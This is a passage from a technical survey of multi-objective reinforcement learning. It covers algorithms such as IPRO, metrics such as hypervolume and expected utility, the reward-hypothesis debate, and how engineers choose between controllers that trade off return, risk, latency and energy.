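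In an honours thesis, *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, Ding (2022) tested ways around this problem on a small simulated trading task, using a version of Q-learning, the method behind DQN. Redesigning the reward helped in the original task but not in a variant of it. Giving the policy statistics from its other episodes also helped, but some of the 20 runs still learned the wrong policy. Learning a whole sequence of actions as one unit avoids the problem in principle, but the number of sequences grows too quickly for larger tasks. Noisy value estimates caused errors under every method.

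### A set of policies for unknown preferences

When nobody knows the user's preferences in advance, the algorithm has to learn several policies. The simplest approach is to repeat single-policy training with different weights, as Hayes and colleagues did for the dam. Many recent algorithms instead train one network that takes the weights as an additional input, so it can adapt its behaviour when the preferences change.

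Röpke's algorithm, iterated Pareto referent optimisation (IPRO), can also find policies that no weighted sum selects. Here is how it would work for the household robot, if random choices are not allowed:

1. Train one policy for each objective alone. The results, (10, 0) and (0, 10), show that no policy can do better than (10, 10). With (0, 0) as the lower limit, the whole front has to be inside this square.
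2. Pick a target in the unexplored part of the square, such as (0, 0).
3. Train a policy to beat the target on every objective, by making its smallest gain over the target as large as possible. The smallest gain is 0 for (10, 0) and (0, 10), and 4 for rough cleaning, so training finds (4, 4).
4. Cross out everything worse than (4, 4) on both objectives. Cross out everything better on both as well, since training would have found it.
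5. Repeat with the new targets (4, 0) and (0, 4). No policy beats either of them on both objectives, so cross out everything above them. Nothing is left to explore, and the three policies are the full front.

In practice the algorithm stops when the largest unexplored gap is smaller than a tolerance set by the user. Röpke proves that it then has an approximation of the whole front, assuming that the training in step 3 always finds a suitable policy if one exists. Neural network training does not guarantee this.

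Röpke compared IPRO with three other algorithms over five seeds each. Envelope and GPI-LS learn policies for weighted sums of the objectives, and PCN trains a network to reach whatever return vector the user requests. The comparison used three environments. In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine trades off treasure value against fuel. In Minecart, a cart collects two kinds of ore while trying to save fuel. In MO-Reacher, a robot arm tries to stay close to four balls at once. The table gives the largest amount by which each algorithm's set of policies falls short of any policy on the best known front, so lower is better.

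| Algorithm | Deep Sea Treasure | Minecart | MO-Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRO with PPO | 0.0 | 0.66 | 5.75 |
| IPRO with A2C | 0.2 | 0.54 | 2.84 |
| IPRO with DQN | 0.0 | 1.11 | 15.02 |
| PCN | 0.0 | 0.67 | 18.95 |
| GPI-LS | 5.2 | 0.42 | 8.5 |
| Envelope | 28.6 | 0.42 | 11.41 |

The shape of the front explains much of this. Deep Sea Treasure has policies like (4, 4) that no weighted sum selects, so the two weighted-sum methods, GPI-LS and Envelope, miss them. By design, weighted sums can reach the whole front in Minecart, and these two methods come closest there. Weighted sums can also reach most of MO-Reacher's front, but IPRO with A2C or PPO did better. The training algorithm inside IPRO matters a lot, since the DQN version is the worst of all six methods on Minecart.

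IPRO usually needed more experience than the other methods because it learns one policy at a time. Röpke's learning curves also leave out a pre-training phase, and he gave IPRO the corners of the search region in advance, so the training needed to find them isn't counted.

### Scoring a set of policies

The most common score for comparing sets of policies is hypervolume, the size of the region of objective space that a set dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two objectives, this is an area. Each policy covers the rectangle between its returns and the reference point, and overlapping parts count once.

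With a reference point of (0, 0), the hypervolume for the household robot is 4 × 4 = 16, all of it from the point (4, 4). The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) add no area because their rectangles each have a side of length zero. Removing the kitchen-only policy therefore leaves the hypervolume unchanged, even though that policy is the best one for anyone who cares only about the kitchen.

With a reference point of (−1, −1), the area divides into three vertical strips. The first is 1 wide and 11 high, the second is 4 wide and 5 high, and the third is 6 wide and 1 high:

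$$1 \times 11 + 4 \times 5 + 6 \times 1 = 37$$

Now dropping the kitchen-only policy lowers the hypervolume to 31.

Expected utility instead averages over the users who might choose from the set. Each possible user picks their favourite policy, and the score is the mean utility they get:

$$\text{EU}(\mathcal{S}) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} u(\mathbf{V}^\pi)\right]$$

The expected utility metric needs no reference point, but it does need an assumption about what users prefer. Most papers assume that each user values a weighted sum of the objectives and that all weights are equally likely.

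Sparsity measures the gaps between neighbouring policies. The algorithm sorts the set by each objective $j$ in turn, squares the differences between neighbours and adds them up:

$$\text{Sparsity}(\mathcal{S}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|-1}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{S}|-1}\left(\tilde{S}_j(i) - \tilde{S}_j(i+1)\right)^2$$

Here $\tilde{S}_j(i)$ is the $i$-th value in the sorted list for objective $j$. Lower is better, because small gaps give users finer choices.

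The scores disagree about which of the robot's policies matter:

| Set of policies | Hypervolume from (0, 0) | Hypervolume from (−1, −1) | Hypervolume from (−10, −10) | Expected utility, weighted sums | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all three | 16 | 37 | 316 | 7.5 | 52 |
| without (10, 0) | 16 | 31 | 256 | 5.8 | 52 |
| without (4, 4) | 0 | 21 | 300 | 7.5 | 200 |

With a reference point of (0, 0), only rough cleaning contributes to the hypervolume. With a reference point of (−10, −10), it adds just 16 of the 316 points, while the kitchen-only policy adds 60. Rough cleaning adds nothing to expected utility, because no user who scores policies by a weighted sum of the two rooms would choose it. If all users judged the robot by its worse room, rough cleaning would be the only policy with any value.

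*LEMUR* (2026), which learns from people's stated preferences, defends hypervolume as the only common score that always rises when one set dominates another. The first column shows that this holds only if every policy is strictly better than the reference point on all objectives. Felten, Alegre and colleagues (2023), in *A Toolkit for Reliable Benchmarking and Research in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using an estimate of the worst possible return on each objective as the reference point. For the household robot that would be (0, 0), and the two extreme policies would then add nothing to the hypervolume. A point slightly below the worst possible return avoids this, but one far below every policy makes the extreme policies contribute much more than the balanced ones.

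Hypervolume also has no unit that a user would recognise. When Hayes and colleagues trained on the dam, one iteration nearly doubled expected utility but raised hypervolume by only 30%. They prefer scores that depend on utility, such as maximum utility loss, which is the most utility any user could lose by choosing from a given set of policies rather than from the full front. Without the kitchen-only policy, the maximum loss is 6, because a user who cares only about the kitchen gets 4 points instead of 10.

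Sparsity isn't enough on its own either. A set with only (4, 4) and (5, 3) has a sparsity of 2, far better than the full set's 52, but it offers users almost no choice. Sparsity is also undefined for a single policy, as happened with one method on three of the four tasks in *LEMUR*. *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore recommends reporting sparsity together with hypervolume.

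### Does the network follow the stated preference?

None of these scores measures whether a network that takes weights as an input responds to them correctly. A faulty network might clean the bathroom when the user puts more weight on the kitchen, and the kitchen when the user puts more weight on the bathroom. It would still produce both (10, 0) and (0, 10), so its hypervolume would match a working network's. Its expected utility would also match, at 7.5, if the evaluator picks the best policy in the set for each weight.

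*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which takes the return of the policy that the network actually produces for each weight:

$$\text{EUM} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\left[\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{G}^{\pi_\mathbf{w}}\right]$$

With this version, the faulty network scores 2.5 and the working one scores 7.5, so two papers can both report "expected utility" but measure different things. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which uses rank correlation to check whether the returns change in the same order as the preferences.

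*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of resource-allocation tasks, notes that an agent can also reach a high hypervolume through luck, with policies that come close to the front only some of the time. The policies that miss do not lower the score, but a user who asks for a single policy may get one of them.

Picking the most attractive policy from a learned set favours policies whose performance was overestimated by chance, just as saving the best policy of a training run does. Hayes and colleagues recommend evaluating every policy again in separate rollouts before choosing one.

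### Shared tools and what they cover

Felten and colleagues built two open-source libraries to make results comparable. One of them, MO-Gymnasium, offers more than 20 tasks with the same interface as Gymnasium, except that each step returns a vector of rewards. The HalfCheetah task, for example, normally combines speed and energy use with fixed weights, but the multi-objective version returns them separately. An add-on turns the vector back into a weighted sum, so ordinary algorithms can run on the same tasks.

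MORL-Baselines implements multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithms. Felten and colleagues listed eleven in 2023, and eight of them assume that the user's utility is a weighted sum of the objectives. The other three work only with a limited number of possible actions, and two of those are meant for environments without randomness. Every listed algorithm that can control a robot whose motors accept any torque within a range therefore assumes a weighted sum.

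In a benchmark with ten runs per algorithm, the best algorithms on HalfCheetah depended on the metric. GPI-LS and its relative GPI-PD, which also learns a model of the task, had the best hypervolume and expected utility. PGMORL, which improves a population of PPO policies, and CAPQL, which gives SAC the weights as an input, had the best sparsity. Training ranged from 100,000 steps for GPI-PD to 5 million for PGMORL. On Hopper, PGMORL looked much better when results were plotted against training time instead of steps, though the two GPI methods still led. Felten and colleagues did not tune the algorithms thoroughly and present the results as a demonstration of the libraries.

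### Recent theory

For weighted sums, additional objectives turn out to need little extra data. *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) considers problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, in which the algorithm can query a simulator from any state. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of queries needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best return is

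$$\frac{S A H^3}{\varepsilon^2}\, \min\{S,\, \log(em)\}$$

where $m$ is the number of objectives. Going from 2 objectives to 100 raises $\log(em)$ from about 1.7 to 5.6, so it takes little more than three times as much data. The result excludes computing time, and it applies to problems small enough to list every state.

Known guarantees for other utility functions are much weaker. *Variance Reduced Policy Gradient Method for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that its algorithm comes close to the best utility of the expected vector, under some assumptions about the policy and the utility function. The batch sizes in the proof imply that the number of episodes grows as $M^5/\varepsilon^2$, where $M$ is the number of objectives, so doubling the number of objectives would take 32 times as many episodes. The bound for the earlier method it improves on is larger by a factor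 of $M/\varepsilon$. Both are upper bounds on what the algorithms need, so they don't show that the problem requires that many episodes.

*AETDICE* (2026) optimises non-linear utilities from a fixed set of recorded data, which would suit a plant that is too expensive or dangerous to experiment on. It treats the utility of the expected return vector and the expected utility of each episode as separate problems, so an engineer still has to decide whether the average over many runs or the result of each run matters to the user.

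## Which measures can go into the reward, and should they be combined into one number?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning assumes that several goals need several rewards, but some of the founders of reinforcement learning disagree. This disagreement also matters for evaluation, because a measure in the reward affects the return, while any other measure has to be recorded separately.

### The case for one number

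The use of episodic return rests on the reward hypothesis, which comes from Richard Sutton. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities. They held that one reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded multi-objective and risk-sensitive methods as solutions to special cases.

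The argument has some force when an engineer is choosing a controller. The machine can run only one at a time, so she has to rank the candidates, and if her ranking is consistent she can give each one a score. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out how consistent a person's preferences must be before a reward can represent them. They consider preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. There are five conditions:

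- Completeness: the person can compare any two options, even if the answer is that she likes them equally.
- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she still does when a coin toss may replace either one with the same third option.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
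- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same first step in front of two histories may shrink her preference between them by a discount factor, but cannot otherwise change it.

Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward based only on the latest step can represent her preferences if and only if all five conditions hold. Their result allows the discount factor to vary from step to step.

Common engineering requirements break some of these conditions. Suppose the average safety cost must stay below 25. Policy X has a return of 60 and a cost of 20, and policy Y has a return of 90 and a cost of 40, so only X is acceptable. Then suppose a coin toss decides each day whether the robot runs its policy or stands still, with no return and no cost. X now averages a return of 30 and a cost of 10, while Y averages 45 and 20. Both meet the limit and Y has the higher return, so the preference reverses, which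 violates independence.

An owner's preferences violate continuity if she would not accept any chance of a collision, however small, for any gain in speed. The owner who judged the household robot by its worse room violates temporal γ-indifference. She has no preference between a clean kitchen and a clean bathroom, but once the robot has cleaned the kitchen, she wants it to clean the bathroom.

Later work mostly accepts the theorem and discusses its conditions. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as settled, given its assumptions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale.

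### Goals that no per-step reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks with several rewards and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on each. They prove that a single reward, with the same states and discount factor, can rank all policies in the same order only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, no such reward can therefore reproduce a rule that maximises the worst return, puts goals in strict order of priority, or counts how many targets a policy meets.

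A building owner may want the rooms to be comfortable at least 80% of the time and, once that is achieved, want to use as little energy as possible. No energy saving makes up for lost comfort below 80%, and extra comfort above it is worth nothing to her. A weighted sum trades energy against comfort at the same rate at every comfort level, so no choice of weights reproduces her preferences.

The result depends on what it means to express a goal. If the goal is a single desired policy, the reward hypothesis is easy to satisfy. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) does so with a reward of +1 when the policy takes the desired action and −1 otherwise. Skalse and Abate concede that such a reward exists for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state. They still require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training rarely finds the best one. Evaluation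 also needs the full ranking, since it compares imperfect controllers. The +1 and −1 reward would not help with evaluation, because whoever writes it must already know the best action in every state.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for risk. Many people would prefer a return of 5 for certain to an even chance of 11 or 0, although the gamble has the higher average. Suppose an owner values a return of $G$ at $\sqrt{G}$. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 to her and the gamble only 1.66. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn such a utility into a reward, which is to pay the policy the change in utility at each step:

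$$r = u(\text{history after the step}) - u(\text{history before it})$$

A step that raises the total from 0 to 1 gets a reward of 1, and a step that raises it from 4 to 5 gets about 0.24. Without discounting, these rewards add up to $\sqrt{G}$, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise them. But the reward for the same event now depends on the total so far, so the policy has to observe that total. Silver and colleagues are therefore right that one reward can represent risk aversion, provided that the state includes the past. Skalse and Abate's result holds when the state leaves the past out.

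### What each side concedes

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied to Silver and colleagues in *Scalar reward is not enough*. They grant that one reward can represent a weighted sum and is enough for some abilities, such as imitation, but they raise three objections. First, weighted sums miss some good policies, as in the household robot example. Second, an agent that receives separate rewards can learn about goals it does not currently value, so it can adapt quickly when its user's preferences change. Third, a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with one entry.

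The last objection is correct, but a more general method is not always better to use. Röpke's IPRO, for example, usually needed more experience than its competitors. Silver and colleagues accept that separate treatment may suit particular applications. Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more goals than single rewards can, but add that these extra goals break at least one of their five conditions.

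Both sides therefore agree that in the simplest case, where the user's utility is a weighted sum known before training, one number is enough and separate rewards only help people see how a policy earned its score. If the weights are unknown or the utility is not a weighted sum, it is safer to keep the rewards separate.

Even then, choosing a policy requires a ranking. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) propose applying a utility function after adding up the rewards, even in tasks with only one reward. Their example is a mining company that must deliver a fixed amount under contract. The reward is the amount mined, and if the company breaks the contract, the utility function subtracts a penalty and an uncertain amount $h$ for damage to its reputation.

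Here is the example with invented figures. Each unit sells for €10, and delivering fewer than 50 units incurs a €100 penalty. Normal operations always produce 60 units, worth €600. Exploratory digging produces 150 units half the time and 20 the other half, so its average value in euros is

$$0.5 \times 1500 + 0.5 \times (200 - 100 - h) = 800 - \frac{h}{2}$$

Digging is better if the damage to the company's reputation is below €400. The algorithm learns a policy for each of many values of $h$, and the managers choose after seeing the results. The same approach would work for the discount factor or for the fraction in CVaR. Vamplew and colleagues' 2024 paper is a proposal without experiments, so it does not show how much training the extra policies need.

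### Four kinds of measure

Whether a missing measure can influence learning depends on what it describes.

| What the measure describes | Examples | How it can influence learning |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps | plant energy, wear, safety cost | an extra entry in the reward vector |
| Whole episodes and their distribution | overshoot, CVaR | a utility applied to whole episodes, or a risk-sensitive algorithm |
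| The policy's computation | inference time, memory | only if the simulator runs in real time or the agent controls its own computing |
| The training procedure | variation between runs, training energy | a search over algorithms and settings |

Plant energy is the easiest to include in the reward, because the total for an episode is the sum of the energy used at each step. Wear can be summed the same way if the engineer estimates it from how much the command changes, but then the state must include the previous command.

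Overshoot is a maximum over the episode, so summing it over time steps would give the wrong value. Instead, the state can include the largest overshoot so far, and the reward can penalize only increases in it. If a joint swings 2° past its target and later 0.4° past it, the first swing gets a penalty of 2 points and the second gets none.

CVaR is harder, because whether an episode is among the worst 10% depends on the other episodes. A standard formula rewrites it using a threshold $\nu$:

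$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\nu - \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\, \nu - G)\right]$$

For controller B, which scores 1000 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, setting $\nu = 1000$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ gives $1000 - 10 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 0$, the average of its worst 10% of episodes. With the threshold $\nu$ fixed, the formula gives each episode a utility, which a policy that observes its running total of reward can learn to maximise. The algorithm also has to search for the right threshold, which changes as the policy improves. Risk-sensitive methods often learn the whole distribution of returns instead.

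### Tests in place of a handcrafted reward

Engineers often find it easier to state requirements for a whole run than to assign a reward to each step. *Test-driven Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control*, by Yu, Wu and Ke, presents a method called TdRL that lets them do this. The designer writes pass-fail tests, which define success, and indicative tests, which return a number that guides learning. The DeepMind Control Suite's counterpart to Walker2d is a two-legged robot that has to run. Its requirements are a nearly upright torso, a torso height above 1.2 and a speed of 8.

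Training then works as follows:

1. The policy plays episodes, and the algorithm runs every test on each one.
2. It compares pairs of episodes. The one that passes more tests wins. If they are level, the algorithm looks at the hardest tests first, and then at the indicative results, starting with the measure that training has improved least.
3. A small network learns to turn the indicative results into one return that agrees with these comparisons.
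4. A second network splits that return into a reward for each step, and SAC trains the policy on it.

The designer never sets weights, but the policy still learns from one number. Skalse and Abate prove that per-step rewards cannot, in general, express certain goals. A strict order of priorities is similar to those goals, so the learned reward can only approximate the designer's ranking.

On the running task, SAC with the suite's own reward kept the torso upright but too low. The suite's reward formula suggests why:

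$$\frac{3 \times \text{height} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \frac{5 \times \text{speed} + 1}{6}$$

Each term is a score of at most 1. Starting from a perfect score, a drop of 0.2 in the height term lowers the reward by 15%, and the same drop in the speed term lowers it by 17%, so crouching is worthwhile if it makes the robot slightly faster. The TdRL policy ran about as fast and met the height requirement. It was less steady on all three measures, which Yu and colleagues attribute to judging whole episodes rather than single steps. They suggest adding a test for variation in height.

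Across four tasks with ten seeds each, TdRL matched or beat SAC trained on the suite's rewards, though it learned more slowly at first. With PPO in place of SAC, TdRL did about as well on some tasks and much worse on others. The tests used only quantities already in the suite's rewards, so the results show that tests can replace weights, but not that they can capture goals the original designers left out.

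### When the agent controls its own computing

A fixed network takes about the same time to compute any action. Subtracting inference time from the reward would therefore lower the return of every policy that uses the network by about the same amount in episodes of equal length, and would not affect what the policy learns. Two alternatives are to run the simulator in real time, which gives the policy a reason to avoid late actions, or to give the agent decisions that change how much it computes.

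Wang and Beltrame (2024), in *Variable Time Step Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, let the policy choose how long each action lasts, from 0.02 to 0.5 seconds. Their algorithm, MOSEAC, extends SAC and uses the reward

$$R = \alpha_m R_t \frac{D_{\min}}{D} - \alpha_\varepsilon$$

where $R_t$ is the task reward, $D$ the action's duration and $D_{\min}$ the shortest duration allowed. The fixed charge $\alpha_\varepsilon$ makes every decision cost something, so the policy has a reason to make fewer of them.

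On a small rover with an embedded computer, MOSEAC used much less processing power than SAC at fixed rates:

| Controller | Main processor use | Graphics processor use |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEAC | 11.4% | 2.8% |
| SAC, 10 decisions per second | 16.8% | 13.8% |
| SAC, 60 decisions per second | 31.4% | 27.9% |

In 100 simulated navigation tasks, MOSEAC made about 10 decisions in 4.3 seconds, or 2.3 per second. That is 26 times fewer than SAC at its faster rate, but the main processor's load fell by less than a factor of three, presumably because much of the load does not come from the policy. Wang and Beltrame call the number of decisions "energy", so their energy results are not in joules. They also left SAC out of the comparison of task performance because it had trained poorly. MOSEAC therefore reduced decisions and processor load, but the study does not show how its task performance compares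 with that of a well-trained fixed-rate controller.

The reward also contains a hidden trade-off. Crossing a boundary line carries a penalty of 30 points, but the formula multiplies it by $D_{\min}/D$, so a 0.5-second action reduces it to 1.2 points. During training, $\alpha_m$ also rises and $\alpha_\varepsilon$ falls whenever the average reward is declining. Returns from different stages of training are therefore on different scales, and nobody chose the final penalty for a decision.

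*TetraRL* (Li, Shirvani and Liu, 2026) keeps the measures separate for longer. It is for robots that keep training on their own computers. A second learned controller, running alongside the ordinary policy, observes the computer's timing, memory, power and temperature, and adjusts processor speeds and training settings such as batch size. The controller's reward vector has four entries, for latency, task reward, memory and energy. The controller also takes four user-supplied weights as input, so a robot with a low battery can put more weight on energy without retraining. A separate safety layer replaces settings that would break a hardware limit.

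Li and colleagues argue that the four goals conflict and need joint control, but some of their own measurements show little conflict. When they varied the GPU's clock speed while training DQN on the Atari game Breakout, 918 MHz gave both the shortest time per step and the lowest energy use. Enlarging the replay buffer beyond 50,000 steps more than doubled memory use without raising the best score.

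The largest reported savings come from stopping early. On the easier cart-pole task, TetraRL cut DQN's training time from 193 to 20 seconds because it stops as soon as one episode reaches the maximum return. One perfect episode is weak evidence that a policy is reliable, and the study's measure of task performance, the best episode of the run, cannot detect the problem. On a longer version of the task, where every method used the same amount of training data, the savings disappeared. These are the results for DQN, averaged over three seeds:

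| How the training settings are chosen | Time | Energy | Peak memory | Best episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed for best learning | 1,053 s | 907 J | 9.57 GB | 500 |
| Fixed for speed | 133 s | 105 J | 9.50 GB | 500 |
| R3, which adapts to latency and memory | 267 s | 223 J | 9.61 GB | 500 |
| DuoJoule, which adapts to latency and energy | 265 s | 222 J | 9.48 GB | 500 |
| TetraRL | 268 s | 220 J | 9.48 GB | 500 |

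TetraRL did about as well as the two older adaptive systems, while the fixed fast settings took half as much time and energy. Those settings are riskier with other algorithms. With double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimated values, their best episodes averaged 428, while TetraRL reached 500. The absolute energy figures look too low, since 220 J over 268 seconds averages 0.8 W, and the same computer averaged more than 4 W in the study's power measurements on Breakout.

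The controller also uses computing time. Li and colleagues give its overhead as 4.4% of each step, but this leaves out the time needed to change processor speeds. Including that time raises the overhead to 40%, although changing speeds only once every ten steps would spread the added time over those steps.

### Measures that belong to the training procedure

TetraRL can reduce the energy of a training run because it makes decisions during the run, but it cannot reduce the variation between runs in the same way. Suppose an algorithm reaches a return of 800 in nine runs and 0 in the tenth. Each policy is trained only on its own run, so its reward cannot depend on the results of the other nine.

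The right place for this measure is one level up. Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, a survey of methods that automate the design of training, write the ordinary problem as

$$\max_{\theta} J(\theta; \zeta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, and $\zeta$ for everything that training does not set, from a single setting to the whole algorithm. Training adjusts $\theta$ to maximise return, and an outer search tries different values of $\zeta$. The outer search can score complete training runs, so its score can include the return of a bad run, the number of failures or the electricity used. It can also keep these measures separate and produce a Pareto front of algorithms. This differs from multi-objective reinforcement learning, where the policy receives a vector of rewards at every step.

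In the earlier example, the outer search used 600 kWh to try 20 settings with ten seeds each, and estimating the 5th percentile of a setting's results takes at least twice as many runs. A search for an efficient algorithm could therefore use more electricity than the algorithm saves. The best setting can also change during training, because the data come from a policy that keeps changing.

### How much does multi-objective learning solve?

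Multi-objective learning deals well with one of the original complaints about average return, that a weighted sum hides how the policy did on each goal. It helps much less in choosing between the invented controllers A, B, C and D, which differ in their failures, inference time and training energy. A reward vector for, say, tracking accuracy and plant energy contains none of these. A utility applied to each episode could lead an algorithm to favor A's steady results over B's. C's late commands would affect its return only in a simulator that runs in real time, and D's low training energy would count only in a search over algorithms.

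But the engineer can use any of these measures without putting it in the reward. She can test all four finished controllers for failures and late commands, look up the energy their training used, and then choose one. Adding a measure to the reward or the outer search is worthwhile when she wants training to produce controllers that do better on it.

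## How do practitioners choose between policies that are good at different things?

The engineer who tested controllers A, B, C and D cannot choose which to install from her measurements alone. C has the highest mean return but is the slowest and needed the most energy to train, while D has the lowest mean return but is the fastest and needed the least energy. B matches A's mean return with slightly less time and energy, but its worst 10% of episodes average 0, whereas A, C and D each get the same return in every episode. Each controller beats each of the others on at least one of the four metrics, so none dominates another. To choose, the engineer has to know what the owner wants. There are several ways to take the owner's preferences into account, and they give different answers for these four controllers.

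### Weights fixed before training

If an engineer combines the objectives into a weighted sum and fixes the weights before training, the algorithm produces one policy and nobody has to choose afterwards. This method assumes that someone knows the right weight for each objective in advance, and that the weight stays right however well the policy already does on that objective.

The same rule works on finished controllers. Suppose the owner charges $\lambda$ points of return for each kWh of training energy:

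$$\text{score} = \text{mean return} - \lambda \times \text{training energy}$$

C wins if $\lambda$ is below about 0.96, B wins between 0.96 and 3.3, and D wins above that. A never wins, because B has the same mean return and uses less energy. The winner also depends on which metrics the score includes. If the worst-10% average is added with a weight of 0.1, B never wins, and A wins when $\lambda$ is between 1.1 and 2.75.

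Weights are easiest to defend when the objectives have market prices. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a company that buys and sells goods on an open market, where utility is the sum of each good's quantity times its price. Knox and colleagues suggest doing the same for driving by expressing every outcome in money, including the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, so removing a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $11.60. Other outcomes are harder to price. A car that always stops halfway makes the same average progress as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, but Knox and colleagues strongly prefer the second.

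The effect of a given weight is also hard to predict. Hayes and colleagues point out that doubling the reward for power output does not double the power. The earlier household robot example is an extreme case, because moving the kitchen's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the best policy from cleaning only the bathroom to cleaning only the kitchen.

### Hard limits on some metrics

Another method is to set limits on some metrics, discard every controller that breaks one, and choose the remaining controller that does best on the other metrics. This assumes that nothing can make up for breaking a limit, and that staying further inside it has no value.

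The 20 ms control period is a natural limit, and it removes C. Suppose the owner also refuses any controller whose worst 10% of episodes average less than 500. That removes B and leaves A and D. D's 1 ms now counts for no more than A's 6 ms, so the choice depends on return and energy. A returns 20 points more and needed 8 kWh more to train, so the break-even price is

$$\frac{900 - 880}{10 - 2} = 2.5 \text{ points per kWh}$$

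If the owner values a kWh at less than 2.5 points of return, A wins. If she values it at more, D wins.

Some systems enforce limits while the policy is running. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes a learned controller for a factory's energy converters and storage. When temperatures leave the allowed range, the building automation system temporarily overrides the learned controller with simple rules. This protects the plant whichever policy the engineer installs. But if a policy often triggers the rules, part of its return comes from the rules' actions, so evaluators should also count the overrides when comparing policies.

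### A strict order of priorities

The owner can instead rank the objectives and compare controllers on the most important one, using the next only to break ties. This assumes that no gain on a lower objective makes up for even a tiny loss on a higher one. She would choose C if she ranked the worst-10% average first, without needing the other metrics, and D if she ranked inference time first.

Exact ties are rare, so a strict order of objectives usually amounts to optimising the first one alone. Hayes and colleagues describe a remedy called slack, which is the loss on the first objective that the user will accept in return for gains on the next. Someone still has to choose the slack, and that choice can change which policy wins. If the worst-10% average comes first and inference time second, C wins with a slack below 50 points, A wins from 50 to just under 70, and D wins from 70 upwards.

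*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* (2025) applies this kind of order to robots to reduce energy use without giving up task reward. It trains one network to estimate task return and another to estimate energy use. According to the paper, training may barely reduce energy use if the energy weight is too low, and optimising a mixture of conflicting objectives can make learning worse.

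### Inspecting the Pareto front after training

When an algorithm has learned a set of policies, practitioners can compare the results before choosing one, without writing a formula that combines the objectives. This approach assumes that the set is small enough to examine and that the objective values describe the policies well.

The second assumption can fail. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) uses a test environment in which neighbouring policies on the front behave completely differently, some always heading left and others always heading right. Someone who looks only at the returns might swap one for the other without expecting any change. The paper's workflow measures how much two policies differ in behaviour and in objective values, and flags pairs whose behaviour differs far more than their returns suggest for a person to inspect.

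Software can also shorten the list. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), a Pinterest paper on recommendations rather than control, evaluates 25 weightings of two measures of user activity and drops the dominated policies. From the rest, it selects one near each end of the front and a balanced one in between, known as the knee. This makes the decision manageable, but anyone who always picks the knee assumes that the users or the company want a balance.

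A policy that takes the objective weights as an input lets the user change the trade-off between objectives during use. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) trains one for trucks, with weights for safety, time and energy efficiency. The policy covers only the trade-offs that are best under some weighted sum of the objectives.

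### Learning preferences by asking

Many people find it easier to say which of two results they prefer than to state a weight, but their preferences can be used to estimate the weight. If the owner prefers A to D, her weight on energy is below 2.5 points per kWh. The engineer can then ask about an imaginary controller that returns 890 after 2 kWh of training. If the owner prefers it to A, she would give up 10 points to save 8 kWh, so her weight is above 1.25. Each further question can halve the range, as long as her weight is constant and her answers are consistent.

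Hayes and colleagues describe methods that do not need a fixed trade-off rate between objectives. One builds a statistical model of the user's utility function from the user's comparisons, assuming only that more of an objective is never worse. In another, the user sets a target during training, sees what returns the system can reach, and can then revise the target.

Comparisons reveal less when the objectives haven't been specified. An owner who always picks the smoother of two runs may care about noise, wear or electricity, and if all three fall together, her choices don't reveal which she cares about. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies how to learn the objectives themselves from comparisons, without asking for weights.

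*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds weights to the questions, such as which of two runs is better if speed counts for 70% and energy for 30%. The paper proves that policies learned this way can cover the whole convex Pareto front, the part that weighted sums can reach. But many people would find such questions hard to answer, since the weights may not be their own.

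*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* reports that when comparisons are pooled from several people, a standard way of learning a reward from them can violate a preference they all share. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a stakeholder's stated preferences. It warns that the measure may mislead designers if those statements do not reflect what the person believes.

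### Which method suits whom?

Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, mainly by when the user's preferences become known:

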